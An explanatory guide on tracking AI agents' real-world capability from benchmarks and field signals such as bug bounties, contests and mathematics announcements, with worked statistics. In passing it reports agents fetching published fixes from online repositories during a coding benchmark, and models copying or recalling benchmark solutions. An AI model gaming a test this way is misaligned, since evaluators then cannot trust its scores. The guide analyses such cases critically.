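# How to track the real-world capability of AI agents from evidence outside academic papers

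## What is being tracked, and why benchmarks do not settle it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a terminal (a window for typing commands). A chatbot can explain why a program might be failing, while an agent reads the code, changes it, runs it, and tries again if the change did not work. Companies sell agents for programming, customer service, research and office work, and criminals have begun to use them too.

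Most published evidence about what agents can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, run in a controlled setting so that systems can be compared. There is also a large, untidy body of field signals, meaning evidence of what agents do that arises outside tests built to measure them. Examples include payouts for security holes, contest results, job records, police statistics and traffic counts.

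### The model and the software around it

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory, checks and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the two together. News reports about an agent also describe what the model and harness did together.

Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites leaderboard results in which the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness designed for coding and 34% in a general-purpose one. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found a much smaller effect. They ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and, unlike most earlier researchers, also reran each model with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the harness altered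 the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning an unchanged setup. A few combinations of model and harness showed larger differences. One harness scored 8 to 9 points below the others with one model, but 14 points above one of them with a different model.

These results are more consistent than they seem. Liu and Han compared mature coding products with one another, not a coding product with a generalist. Stronger models also seem to depend less on the harness. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), the advantage of an elaborate harness over a minimal one fell from 13.6 points to 5.5 between one Claude model and its successor. A poorly matched harness can probably still halve a score, while good ones have similar success rates but can differ widely in price. For one of Liu and Han's models, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

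### One repair in ten

Suppose an agent correctly repairs faults in a bank's payment program once in ten tries, while an expert programmer watches, discards the nine bad repairs and keeps the good one. Whether this agent "can fix software" depends on which of four things the speaker means.

Upper-bound capability is the best an agent can achieve with ample money, time and expert help. The bank's agent does well by that standard. If its tries are independent, the chance of at least one good repair in *k* tries is 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 65% for ten tries and more than 99% for fifty. Evaluators call this measure pass@k. They also use a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all *k* tries succeed. For the bank's agent, the chance that three tries all succeed is one in a thousand.

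This result depends heavily on the assumption that the tries are independent. "One in ten" might instead mean that the agent always repairs one kind of fault and never the other nine, in which case a thousand more tries would not repair any of the others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, therefore measured reach (which tasks a model can solve at all) separately from reliability (how often it solves the tasks within its reach). They counted a task as within reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in that analysis and greater reliability on five.

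In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that upper bounds are useful as early warning, because what an agent does today with a large budget and a helper may soon be cheap and common. They spent about $1,000 having an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

Deployed capability is what agents that people can actually use achieve in ordinary conditions, with their usual cost, errors and supervision. By this measure the bank's agent looks much worse. Suppose checking a proposed repair takes a programmer 20 minutes and writing one by hand takes two hours. If one proposal in ten is good, the programmer spends an average of 200 minutes checking proposals to save 120 minutes of work. The agent breaks even at one success in six, and at one in two it cuts the job to 40 minutes. This ignores the agent's own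 price and any bad repair the programmer misses, both of which raise the success rate needed to break even. A modest rise in success rate can therefore make a useless tool valuable, and slower checking can undo the gain even if the agent hasn't changed. A score attached to a model's name also leaves out what *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) says a working developer wants to know: the cost per solved task, the time to completion and the amount of oversight needed.

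Adoption is how much agents are used, whether or not they succeed, so it can rise or fall without any change in what they can do. The bank might buy the agent that succeeds one time in ten, and give it to five thousand programmers, because it came bundled with other software. It might refuse an agent that succeeds nine times in ten because the bank's lawyers forbid sending code outside the building.

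Economic or social effect is what happens as a result, such as fewer outages, cheaper software, lost jobs or stolen money. It can run opposite to the other three. In early 2025, the independent evaluator METR found that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers, at a time when the best models could complete 40 to 52% of the tasks on a leading coding benchmark. A weak agent can also do great damage when its failures don't matter to the person using it. For example, a scammer whose agent fools one person in ten thousand does not have to spend 20 minutes checking each failed attempt.

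Deployed capability is the most useful of the four to track for most decisions about whether to rely on agents or prepare for them. It is also the hardest to observe directly, so people often use an upper bound or a sales figure instead.

### How a benchmark score comes out too high

How well a benchmark score indicates deployed capability depends on construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when construct validity is low. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide the problem into three inferences, any of which can fail: from the score to the capability, from the capability to usefulness in the real world, and from the capability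 to safe, reliable deployment.

SWE-bench Verified is a good example of how the first two fail, because researchers have examined it so thoroughly. It has 500 tasks, each taken from a real fault that volunteers reported and repaired in one of 12 open-source projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and its change is scored on tests it never sees. It passes if the tests that failed because of the fault now pass and the tests that already passed still do. This is close to the bank's problem, and the benchmark counts every failure, which most field signals do not.

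Any benchmark task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for, as Kapoor and colleagues observe, and some of the platforms that run benchmarks are also used to train models. A developer can therefore raise a score by training a model on very similar tasks, but the skill may not carry over to messier code, such as a bank's.

Benchmark answers can also leak into training data. The repairs behind SWE-bench Verified are public, and models learn from public code. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created the Verified set, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's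 Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number alone.

Agents can also look up the answer during the test. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the actual fix from the project's online code repository. Liu and Han discarded those runs and turned off web access, which an evaluator who looked only at final scores would have had no reason to do.

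Even when an agent passes a benchmark's tests honestly, its code may not be good enough for a project to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without being told whether a human or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. They also accepted only 68% of the human-written repairs that the projects had actually adopted. After METR corrected for that, the automatic scores were still about 24 points too high. The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what they could do. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and I would be wary of applying the 24-point figure to current models. The distinction between passing the tests and satisfying a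 maintainer should still apply to them.

### How a score comes out too low

The same benchmarks can also understate an agent's capability when evaluators stop it too early. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far more tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) than evaluators normally allow. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, though the gain varied widely between models. On two software benchmarks, the gain was about one point or less because evaluators already allow large token budgets there. Whether a benchmark understates capability therefore depends on how tight the original budget was.

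Other low scores come from obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. An agent that could otherwise book a flight may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep bots out, or hits a limit on requests per minute. Scoring can also be at fault. Kirgis and colleagues list one benchmark where a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate for one model, and another where overly strict marking led to a 17% underestimate.

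The tests in SWE-bench Verified were often wrong. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

A comparison of two of these studies suggests that the errors in the two directions do not cancel out. By OpenAI's figure, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks were so flawed that even a very capable programmer would find them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Eight months later Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark, offline, and it passed about 458 tasks in one harness. Even if every task it did not pass was flawed, it must have passed some 40 others that OpenAI had judged close to impossible. The model may be good at guessing what a badly written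 test requires, which is a real but unusual skill, or it may have remembered the published repairs. The score is the same in both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to the bank, because its faults have no published repairs.

Replacing the benchmark has not solved the problem. OpenAI at first recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tests rejected good work, and others accepted incomplete work. By then, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' own histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly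 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Benchmarks are still the easiest way to compare two agents on equal terms. But no fixed correction converts a score into deployed capability, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the benchmark, the budget and the model.

### Evidence that nobody designed as a test

Field signals come in five families, and the people who produce them have other things on their minds than measuring what agents can do.

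- Bug bounties: software companies, often through platforms such as HackerOne, pay outsiders to report security holes so that they can close them before an attacker gets in.
- Contests: universities, companies and sites such as Kaggle, which hosts data-science competitions, set problems and rank the entrants in order to find talent or get a sponsor's problem solved.
- Freelance marketplaces: firms such as Upwork and Fiverr keep records of jobs, bids and payments because they match clients with workers and take a cut.
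- Crime reports: victims, banks and police forces file them to recover money, catch offenders and add up losses.
- Usage data: AI companies log what their customers do in order to bill them and improve the product, and go-betweens such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, count the traffic they handle.

These origins remove some of the faults of benchmarks but introduce others. An agent cannot have memorised the repair for a security hole that nobody has yet found, and a company that pays a bounty has a financial reason to check that the hole is real. But if the bank's one-in-ten agent hunted for bounties, the public record might show one payment and omit the nine bad reports its expert had discarded. Usage data would count all ten attempts equally, as activity. For each family, the question is how closely it tracks deployed capability, and whether it does so better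 or worse than a benchmark.

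## Questions to put to any signal before using it

Suppose the bank's one-in-ten agent goes on sale, and a year later a newspaper reports that agents repaired four times as many faults in banking software as the year before. The agent may have improved, or four times as many banks may have bought it. A simple model keeps these explanations apart:

observed events = attempts × success rate × share reported × share attributed to agents

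Attribution is the judgement that an agent did the work, rather than a person or an older tool. Of the four factors, only the success rate measures capability. The other three depend on how many people try, what they make public, and who or what observers credit.

Two invented examples show how a count of publicly reported agent successes can mislead about capability. In the first, attempts rise from 1,000 to 4,000 while the success rate stays at 10%, and every success is made public and credited to agents. The count rises from 100 to 400 with no gain in capability. In the second, attempts stay at 1,000 and the success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but the share of successes credited to agents halves from 80% to 40% because fewer people mention that they used one. The count stays at 80 despite the gain in capability.

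Because the factors multiply, rough estimates of three of them limit what the fourth can be. If a count triples while attempts grow by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and reporting and attribution hold steady, the success rate has at most doubled and may not have changed.

The model leaves some things out. A success rate can rise because people give agents easier tasks, observers can credit agents with work that people did, and some successes may be false. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives a fuller template for a capability claim: some tool, at some expense and with some human supervision, can do some tasks, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Announcements often omit several of these details. Many of the examples below come from mathematics, where companies regularly announce that AI has solved an open problem and mathematicians have investigated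 those announcements unusually thoroughly.

### Who judges success, and what a mistake costs them

A good judge of an agent's work is independent of the agent's maker and loses something by being wrong. Companies that pay bug bounties fit this description, as do the volunteers behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, who lose working time to bad reports. The weakest judge is the agent itself. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public log of AI attempts at open mathematics problems, warns that it labels a problem "solved" when the model claims to have solved it.

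Independent judges may also be assessing something other than what the reader wants to know. Apple approved an app that Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build, even though its sound switch did nothing and its store screenshot had obvious formatting errors. The approval is good evidence that an agent can get an app through Apple's review, but much weaker evidence that it can make good software.

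The same problem can arise with expert judges. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran an agent on 700 problems listed as open on a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Human graders found 63 answers technically correct, but 50 of those were answers to flawed or misread questions, and only 13 addressed what Erdős had meant to ask. Eight of the 13 turned out to have solutions in the existing literature, which left five that seemed new. Software that checks proofs would not have caught the flawed or misread questions, or the existing solutions.

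### How many attempts lie behind the successes

The success rate in those results depends on which attempts are counted. Of the 200 answers that the graders could judge correct or incorrect, 31.5% were technically correct. But the agent had tried 700 problems. It gave technically correct answers to 9% of them, answers that also addressed the intended question to 1.9%, and answers that were new as well to 0.7%.

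A signal does well on this check if its source fixed the list of attempts before anyone knew the results, and badly if the source doesn't say what was attempted. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten research problems, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find them at roughly $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026) remarked that there was no word on how many other problems the company had paid to attempt without getting a solution.

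OpenAI was more open in October, when it released 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 attempted problems (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). That suggests a success rate of about 9% if each family counts once, or 18% if each manuscript does. Both figures are provisional because about half the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, three were withdrawn and fourteen were revised.

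In a social media post, Tao (2026) pointed out that people whose AI tool makes no progress on an open problem have little incentive to say so, and that such news is less likely to spread when they do. Unreported failures like these are sometimes loosely called censoring. In statistics, censoring means that a case is known to exist but its outcome is only partly known, while truncation means that even the number of missing cases is unknown.

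Suppose a company discloses 100 attempts, of which 20 succeeded and 30 failed, but gives no outcome for the other 50. The success rate must be between 20% and 70%. If the company discloses only the 20 successes, the rate could be anything from almost zero to 100%.

### What people chose, filtered or repaired

Selection bias arises when a case's chance of entering the record depends on how it turned out. Collecting more data does not remove it. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official counts. A survey that recruited people through Facebook got about 250,000 responses a week, but by May 2021 it overestimated the vaccinated share of American adults by 17 percentage points. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by about four points. The Facebook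 survey's error had been only a few points in January, so it also overstated how much vaccination had grown since then.

Bradley and colleagues use a formula that splits the error into three parts:

error = ρ × √((*N* − *n*) / *n*) × σ

Here *N* is the number of cases in the whole population, *n* is the number recorded, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome (how much it varies). ρ is the correlation between a case's outcome and whether it was recorded.

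In an invented example, agents make 100,000 attempts, 10% of all attempts succeed, and 10,000 attempts become public. The square root of the ratio of unpublished to public attempts is 3, and the standard deviation of the outcomes, σ, is 0.3. If the correlation between succeeding and becoming public is only 0.1, the error is 0.1 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The public record would then show a success rate of 19%, nearly double the true rate, and the 10,000 cases would make that figure look very precise.

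Selection can also make two unrelated things look related. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) describes this risk in medical research. Suppose companies announced a result only if the problem was famous or the run was cheap. Among the announcements, famous problems would look more expensive to solve than obscure ones, even if fame and cost were unrelated.

People also shape the result after the agent has finished. In the DeepMind study, an automated checker cut the 700 responses to 212, and mathematicians then narrowed those to 27 for specialists to examine closely. The five new results therefore came from an agent plus a good deal of expert work, which an ordinary user would have to supply.

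A claim that an agent was "autonomous" should come with a log of who stepped in, when and why. Kapoor and colleagues recorded five interventions in their App Store test. Four were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own safeguards or a software crash, and the fifth was needed because the agent lost track of its login details.

### Which agent did the work, and whether the public can use it

A claim about "AI" should name the model and the harness, and say whether outsiders can get both. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, came from an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost "millions of dollars". The result is a remarkable upper bound, but it provides little evidence about the capability of deployed agents.

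Even when the model is public, the harness may not be standard. Liu describes a case in which GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of a known geometry result with an expert guiding it. The same model found one in 20 hours without help inside a harness that Liu and collaborators had built for mathematics. Liu's comparisons are selected cases, so they do not show how much a harness usually matters.

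First Proof gives a better answer. The project tests AI on research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. For its second round, the organisers ran four systems that used models available to the public in May 2026. Tao reports that expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten problems, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. That count combines all four systems, so someone with access to only one might have solved fewer.

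### What it cost, failures included

A successful run can cost a tiny fraction of the total cost per success once failed runs are counted. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, with a limit of $300 per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other models settled none. That works out at roughly $10,000 per solution for the successful model.

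That model then got more attempts, many with larger budgets, which brought the total to five solutions at a cost of over $220,000, or more than $44,000 each. The cheapest successful run cost $47. All three prices are accurate, but a reader deciding whether to pay for such work needs one of the larger two.

Computing is also only part of the cost, as the bank's programmer found when checking repairs. A good answer therefore counts failed runs and human hours, not just the cost of the run that worked. A total can also mislead without a breakdown. Kapoor and colleagues spent roughly $1,000, but only $25 of it went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had finished its review, and a better harness could have avoided most of that expense.

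### Who gains from the announcement

A company that sells a model benefits from reports of the model's success, and so does a researcher who built the harness. This interest makes missing information more suspicious, though it doesn't make the result false. Evidence that runs against the publisher's interest deserves more weight. For example, Feng and colleagues reported that 68.5% of their agent's graded answers were fundamentally flawed, and that none of the five new results would merit a research paper on its own.

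Incentives can also spoil a measure that used to work. This is Goodhart's law, which Tao quotes in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains that researchers may validate a score on the first systems they examine, but later developers build systems to raise that score, and the original validation no longer applies to those systems.

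How much damage this does depends on how often the measure and the true goal are very far apart, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. When extreme gaps are common enough, pushing the measure higher can be useless or even harmful. For instance, if a contest has a loophole worth thousands of points, whoever finds it will tend to finish at the top. It therefore matters exactly what a ranking counts. The HackerOne leaderboard that the company XBOW's agent topped ranked participants by reputation points, not earnings.

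A measure is a good signal if nobody was trying to raise it, or if it is hard to raise without doing the work it measures. A ranking that entrants can easily climb and use in their advertising is a bad signal.

### Whether the target or the rules changed

A success rate means little unless you know how hard the tasks were. In January 2026, Tao estimated that leading models had a success rate of about 1% or 2% on open Erdős problems. With more than 600 problems open, even that rate was enough for about 6 to 12 solutions, mostly to the easiest problems. In a later test by Adamczewski and Bloom, the best model scored 3%.

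The success rate on problems of equal difficulty had almost certainly risen by much more than the small difference between those two figures suggests. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, had chosen the 68 conjectures for their apparent difficulty and interest, and judged that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

How long a problem has been open is a poor guide to its difficulty. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports Tao's warning that the Erdos problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that many of the easier ones never received serious study. A problem may have stayed open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried to solve it.

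Have the tasks and rules stayed the same over time? Ideally, they have. If not, the publisher should date each change and report results separately before and after it. A single trend line through results from different tasks, budgets or entry rules is a bad answer.

### How long the delay is

Field signals describe the agents that did the work, which may be older than the ones on sale when the figures come out. Feng and colleagues ran their agent in early December 2025 and published at the end of January. In those seven weeks, other groups independently reached five of the same 13 results. A good answer gives the date of the work and the model version, not just the publication date.

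A constant delay usually makes a signal understate current capability, because newer agents tend to be better. A changing delay can create a false trend. If a bounty platform clears a six-month backlog in one week, its count of confirmed reports will jump even if the agents haven't changed.

### A short rating form

The answers fit into four fields. The right-hand column fills them in for companies' announcements that AI has solved an open mathematics problem.

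| Field | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the signal tracks | Upper-bound capability, deployed capability, adoption or effect | Mostly upper-bound capability |
| Direction of bias | Whether the level is too high or too low, whether the trend is too steep or too flat, and why | Level too high as a guide to ordinary use, because failures are missing; trend unclear, because attempts and difficulty both change |
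| Delay | Time from the agent's work to the public record | Days to months, often undisclosed |
| Ease of gaming | What it would cost to raise the figure without a better agent | Cheap to pick flattering problems; very hard to fake a computer-checked proof |

The level and the trend need separate entries because a biased signal can still show the direction of change if its bias is stable. The vaccination survey got both wrong. If the direction of the bias is unknown, a confirmed success still proves that the task is possible, but the signal cannot be used to estimate how often agents succeed or how fast they are improving.

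## Reading bug bounty payouts and leaderboards

Bug bounties are closer to an independently judged test than most other real-world evidence, because the company that owns the software decides whether a reported vulnerability (a security hole) is real. But the public mostly sees payout totals and rankings, which don't show how often agents succeed.

### From report to payment

A bounty programme starts with its scope, a list of the products outsiders may attack and the kinds of flaw that qualify. In April 2024 somebody reported a flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, that let one customer delete another's projects. The report identified the faulty lines of code and gave steps to reproduce the problem with two user accounts. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *BountyBench* that bounty reports are often unclear or incomplete and can take weeks to months to settle.

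The company then triages the report, which means an engineer checks that it is in scope, tries to reproduce the flaw and rates its severity. On HackerOne, a report usually ends up with one of five labels.

- Triaged: the company accepts the report but has not yet fixed the flaw.
- Resolved: the company has fixed it.
- Duplicate: somebody else reported the same flaw first, and normally only the first reporter gets paid.
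- Informative: the report may be accurate, but the company sees no need to act.
- Not applicable: the report is wrong or out of scope.

Bug bounty programmes pay mainly according to severity. Many organisations instead run vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports but pay nothing. Reporting a real vulnerability to one of these improves the finder's record but does not add to payout totals.

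Companies reject many bug reports for policy reasons rather than inaccuracy. In *Agents vs. agents*, the search-software company Elastic gives examples from its own programme. Some people report that outsiders can read a product's source code, even though the product is open source. About 40% of the reports Elastic receives about knocking a service offline describe flooding it with thousands of requests, which the programme excludes. The confirmed rate, the share of reports that the software's owner accepts as real vulnerabilities, therefore depends partly on how well an agent knows the programme's rules.

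### XBOW's 1,060 reports

XBOW is a start-up whose agent attacks its customers' websites to find security holes. In 2025 XBOW announced that its agent had ranked first in HackerOne's US ranking. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* breaks down the nearly 1,060 reports behind that result: 130 resolved, 303 triaged, 208 duplicates, 209 informative and 36 not applicable. Almost all the rest were new or awaiting review. Companies had thus accepted 433 reports and reached some decision on 886.

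| Counted as a success | Counted against | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 130 resolved | About 1,060 submitted | 12% |
| 433 resolved or triaged | About 1,060 submitted | 41% |
| 433 resolved or triaged | 886 decided | 49% |
| 641 resolved, triaged or duplicate | 886 decided | 72% |

The 41% figure is too low as a success rate because it treats every undecided report as a failure. The 49% figure is the most useful for a company deciding whether to accept reports from such an agent, since a duplicate takes time to process and reveals nothing new. The 72% figure is a better measure of the agent's skill, because finding a real vulnerability shows skill even if someone else reported it first. It may be slightly too high, since a duplicate can repeat an earlier report that was wrong. The 12% figure depends as much on how quickly companies fix vulnerabilities as on the agent.

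All three higher rates are well above the platform's average. HackerOne's *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* puts the share of valid reports from all participants at roughly 25% in March 2026. That comparison favours XBOW, though, because its 1,060 reports had already passed two filters. XBOW's automated checkers tested each finding, and its security staff then reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. XBOW didn't say how many findings the checkers or the staff rejected. A customer using the agent without staff review would see much the same accuracy if the staff rejected very few findings, but far more false alarms if they rejected half.

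XBOW also chose its agent's targets. HackerOne's programmes cover hundreds of thousands of possible targets, and XBOW built a scoring system to pick those most likely to be worth the effort. It grouped near-identical sites so that the agent would not waste time on copies. Choosing targets is sensible, and human hunters do it too, but it means the rates above are weak evidence of how the agent would do on a website picked at random.

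Two of XBOW's other statements conflict with its own breakdown. The company wrote that programme owners had confirmed every submission, yet 245 reports had ended as informative or not applicable. It also gave severity ratings for reports from the previous 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These add up to 885, more than twice the 433 reports that companies had ever accepted. At least 452 of the ratings must therefore be for reports that no company had accepted, so the 54 rated critical may not all be confirmed vulnerabilities of that severity.

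### What first place measured

HackerOne ranks participants by reputation points, which reflect how many reports they file and what share of them companies accept. A participant can therefore rise by filing many modest findings, including to programmes that pay nothing. Most of XBOW's 303 triaged reports went to unpaid programmes. By early 2026 its account had earned less than $40,000 in about two years, an average of under $93 for each of its 433 accepted reports.

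The findings were also narrow. About 90% of XBOW's score reportedly came from cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets an attacker plant code in a web page so that it runs in other visitors' browsers. These flaws can be serious, but they suit automation unusually well. XBOW's checker could open the page in a browser and test whether the planted code ran. There is no check this simple for a refund process that lets a customer claim the same money twice.

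XBOW has at least indirectly answered some of this criticism. It disclosed the staff review and the unpaid programmes itself. Waisman (2025) wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the leaderboard was "never the goal in itself" but had become the benchmark for whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one. By then the agent had also ranked first globally for the second quarter, and Waisman considered the question settled.

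The evidence supports only the claim that in 2025, an agent with help from expert reviewers could find a common kind of vulnerability across a very large number of websites, and that companies accepted its reports more often than the average participant's. To match a good human bug hunter, an agent would also have to find the flaws that such hunters get paid well for, and we can't tell from a reputation score whether it does.

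XBOW announced in August 2025 that it would stop trying to climb the rankings, so its later absence from the top does not show that agents fell behind. Freelancers led again by early 2026, many of them using AI. HackerOne has since changed its leaderboard to include groups and automated participants, so positions before and after the change may not be comparable.

### What HackerOne's yearly figures add

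HackerOne's 2025 report seems to offer broader evidence. Williams writes in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that the platform received more than 1,100 submissions from "hackbots", its word for autonomous agents. Nearly half were valid, and 78% of the valid ones were for cross-site scripting.

The hackbot figures closely resemble XBOW's. If all of XBOW's nearly 1,060 reports fell within HackerOne's reporting period, they made up about 96% of the hackbot total. If only the 885 from its busiest 90 days did, they made up about 80%. The share of valid reports is also close to XBOW's 49%, and cross-site scripting is the most common vulnerability type in both. HackerOne did not name the participants, so the overlap is an inference, but treating XBOW's announcement and the hackbot figures as independent evidence would probably count the same company twice.

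The payout totals cover people and agents together. HackerOne (2026) reported $89.1 million in bounties for the year to June 2026, up 10% from $81 million in the previous report. In an interview for *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), chief executive Kara Sprague said payouts rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and grew faster still in the third quarter.

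The two growth rates can both be right. Suppose the $81 million covered the year to June 2025 and was split evenly between its halves. A 26% rise would then bring the first half of 2026 to about $51 million, leaving $38 million for the second half of 2025, 6% less than a year before. This dip and sharp rise would fit AI tools becoming much more useful early in 2026, but would fit more participants or a few programmes paying more equally well.

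A total payout is the product of three things:

total payout = reports submitted × confirmed rate × average payment per confirmed report

HackerOne received 46,947 reports in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, while the share that were valid held steady. If that month was typical of the half-year, valid reports rose 76% while payouts rose 26%, so the average payment per valid report fell to about 72% of its earlier level (1.26 / 1.76). Using payouts alone to estimate the growth in valid reports would then have understated it by more than half.

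HackerOne's backlog can also mislead, because an agent's count of resolved reports may stagnate when companies are overwhelmed, even while the agent improves. The number of valid reports still open grew by 131% between 2024 and 2026. The average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62, but that average excludes reports that nobody has fixed.

### "AI vulnerability reports" are about something else

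In its 2026 report, HackerOne put the two-year growth in valid "AI vulnerability reports" at 222%. These reports cover flaws in AI products, whether a person or an AI finds them, so their growth doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities AI agents find. The categories include system prompt leakage, where a chatbot reveals its hidden instructions, and misinformation, where it gives false answers. An agent that finds an ordinary vulnerability in a bank's website doesn't add to the count.

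Much of the growth reflects an increase in the number of AI products to attack. Sprague told Zorz that the number of programmes with AI products in scope had doubled in two years. Reports per programme therefore rose by a factor of about 1.6, while total reports rose by a factor of 3.2.

The growth may also have nearly stopped, though a change of definition between reports is at least as likely. The 2025 report gave a 210% rise in one year, and the 2026 report gave a 222% rise over two years. If both used the same categories and starting year, the increase in the second year was only about 4%, which would be odd when submissions of all kinds were rising fast.

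### Why payouts measure scarcity

A company pays for a finding it could not easily have obtained another way. Skill matters because it makes findings scarce, so a skill that anyone can rent for a few dollars soon stops earning much. Sprague expects this to happen with routine flaws that follow familiar patterns.

Suppose hunters find 100 cross-site scripting flaws a year and companies pay $500 for each, or $50,000 in total. Agents then become good at finding these flaws, reports triple to 300, and companies cut the payment to $100 each. Total payouts fall by 40%, to $30,000, even though the agents have improved.

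Google's rewards have changed in this way. In spring 2026 it raised its top reward to $1.5 million, for taking over the security chip in a Pixel phone without any action by the owner. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* reports that the revised programmes target flaws that automated tools struggle to find, and that Google adjusted rewards for simpler ones. Google warned that single reports might earn less but expected its total payments for 2026 to rise, according to the announcement quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

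Bounties can also go back up. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, reports that in October 2026 Google quadrupled its base rewards for memory safety flaws in Chrome, which are errors in how the browser handles its memory. These flaws did not suddenly become four times as difficult to find, so the size of the increase does not measure a change in difficulty.

Companies' own agents make outside findings scarcer still, and the bugs they find don't appear in payout totals. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes agents that search Chrome's code for security bugs, check one another's findings and propose fixes. Two Chrome releases together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. Google then redirected its rewards towards bugs that its own searches were missing. Outside agents now have to find bugs that Google's agents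 missed, so their success rate could fall even as they improve.

Lower rewards also reduce the number of attempts. According to Williams, HackerOne's 2025 report found that 73% of programmes that cut their payouts received fewer valid reports, and half received fewer critical ones. A drop in confirmed findings after a cut may only mean that the good hunters went elsewhere.

### Two programmes under a flood of reports

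Individual programmes sometimes publish details that are missing from a platform's totals. Wordfence, which protects websites built with WordPress, asks everyone who submits a report whether they used AI. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* shows that the share answering yes rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by the following spring. The number of reports had also grown by 453% since October.

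Most of that growth came from people who said they used AI. If volume had not yet changed when Wordfence began asking about AI use, then for every 100 reports at that point there were later 553, and the number involving AI rose from 16 to about 365. AI-assisted reports would then account for 77% of the increase. If volume had already doubled by late November, they would account for 94% of the increase since then.

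Wordfence argues that researchers have no reason to misreport because it pays the same whether or not they used AI. That removes the financial motive, though some may still not disclose AI use because they fear a reviewer will take their report less seriously. A larger problem is that researchers could answer yes to using "some form of AI" whether an agent searched the code alone or a chatbot corrected their English. The 66% figure is therefore good evidence of adoption but only weak evidence that agents can do the work.

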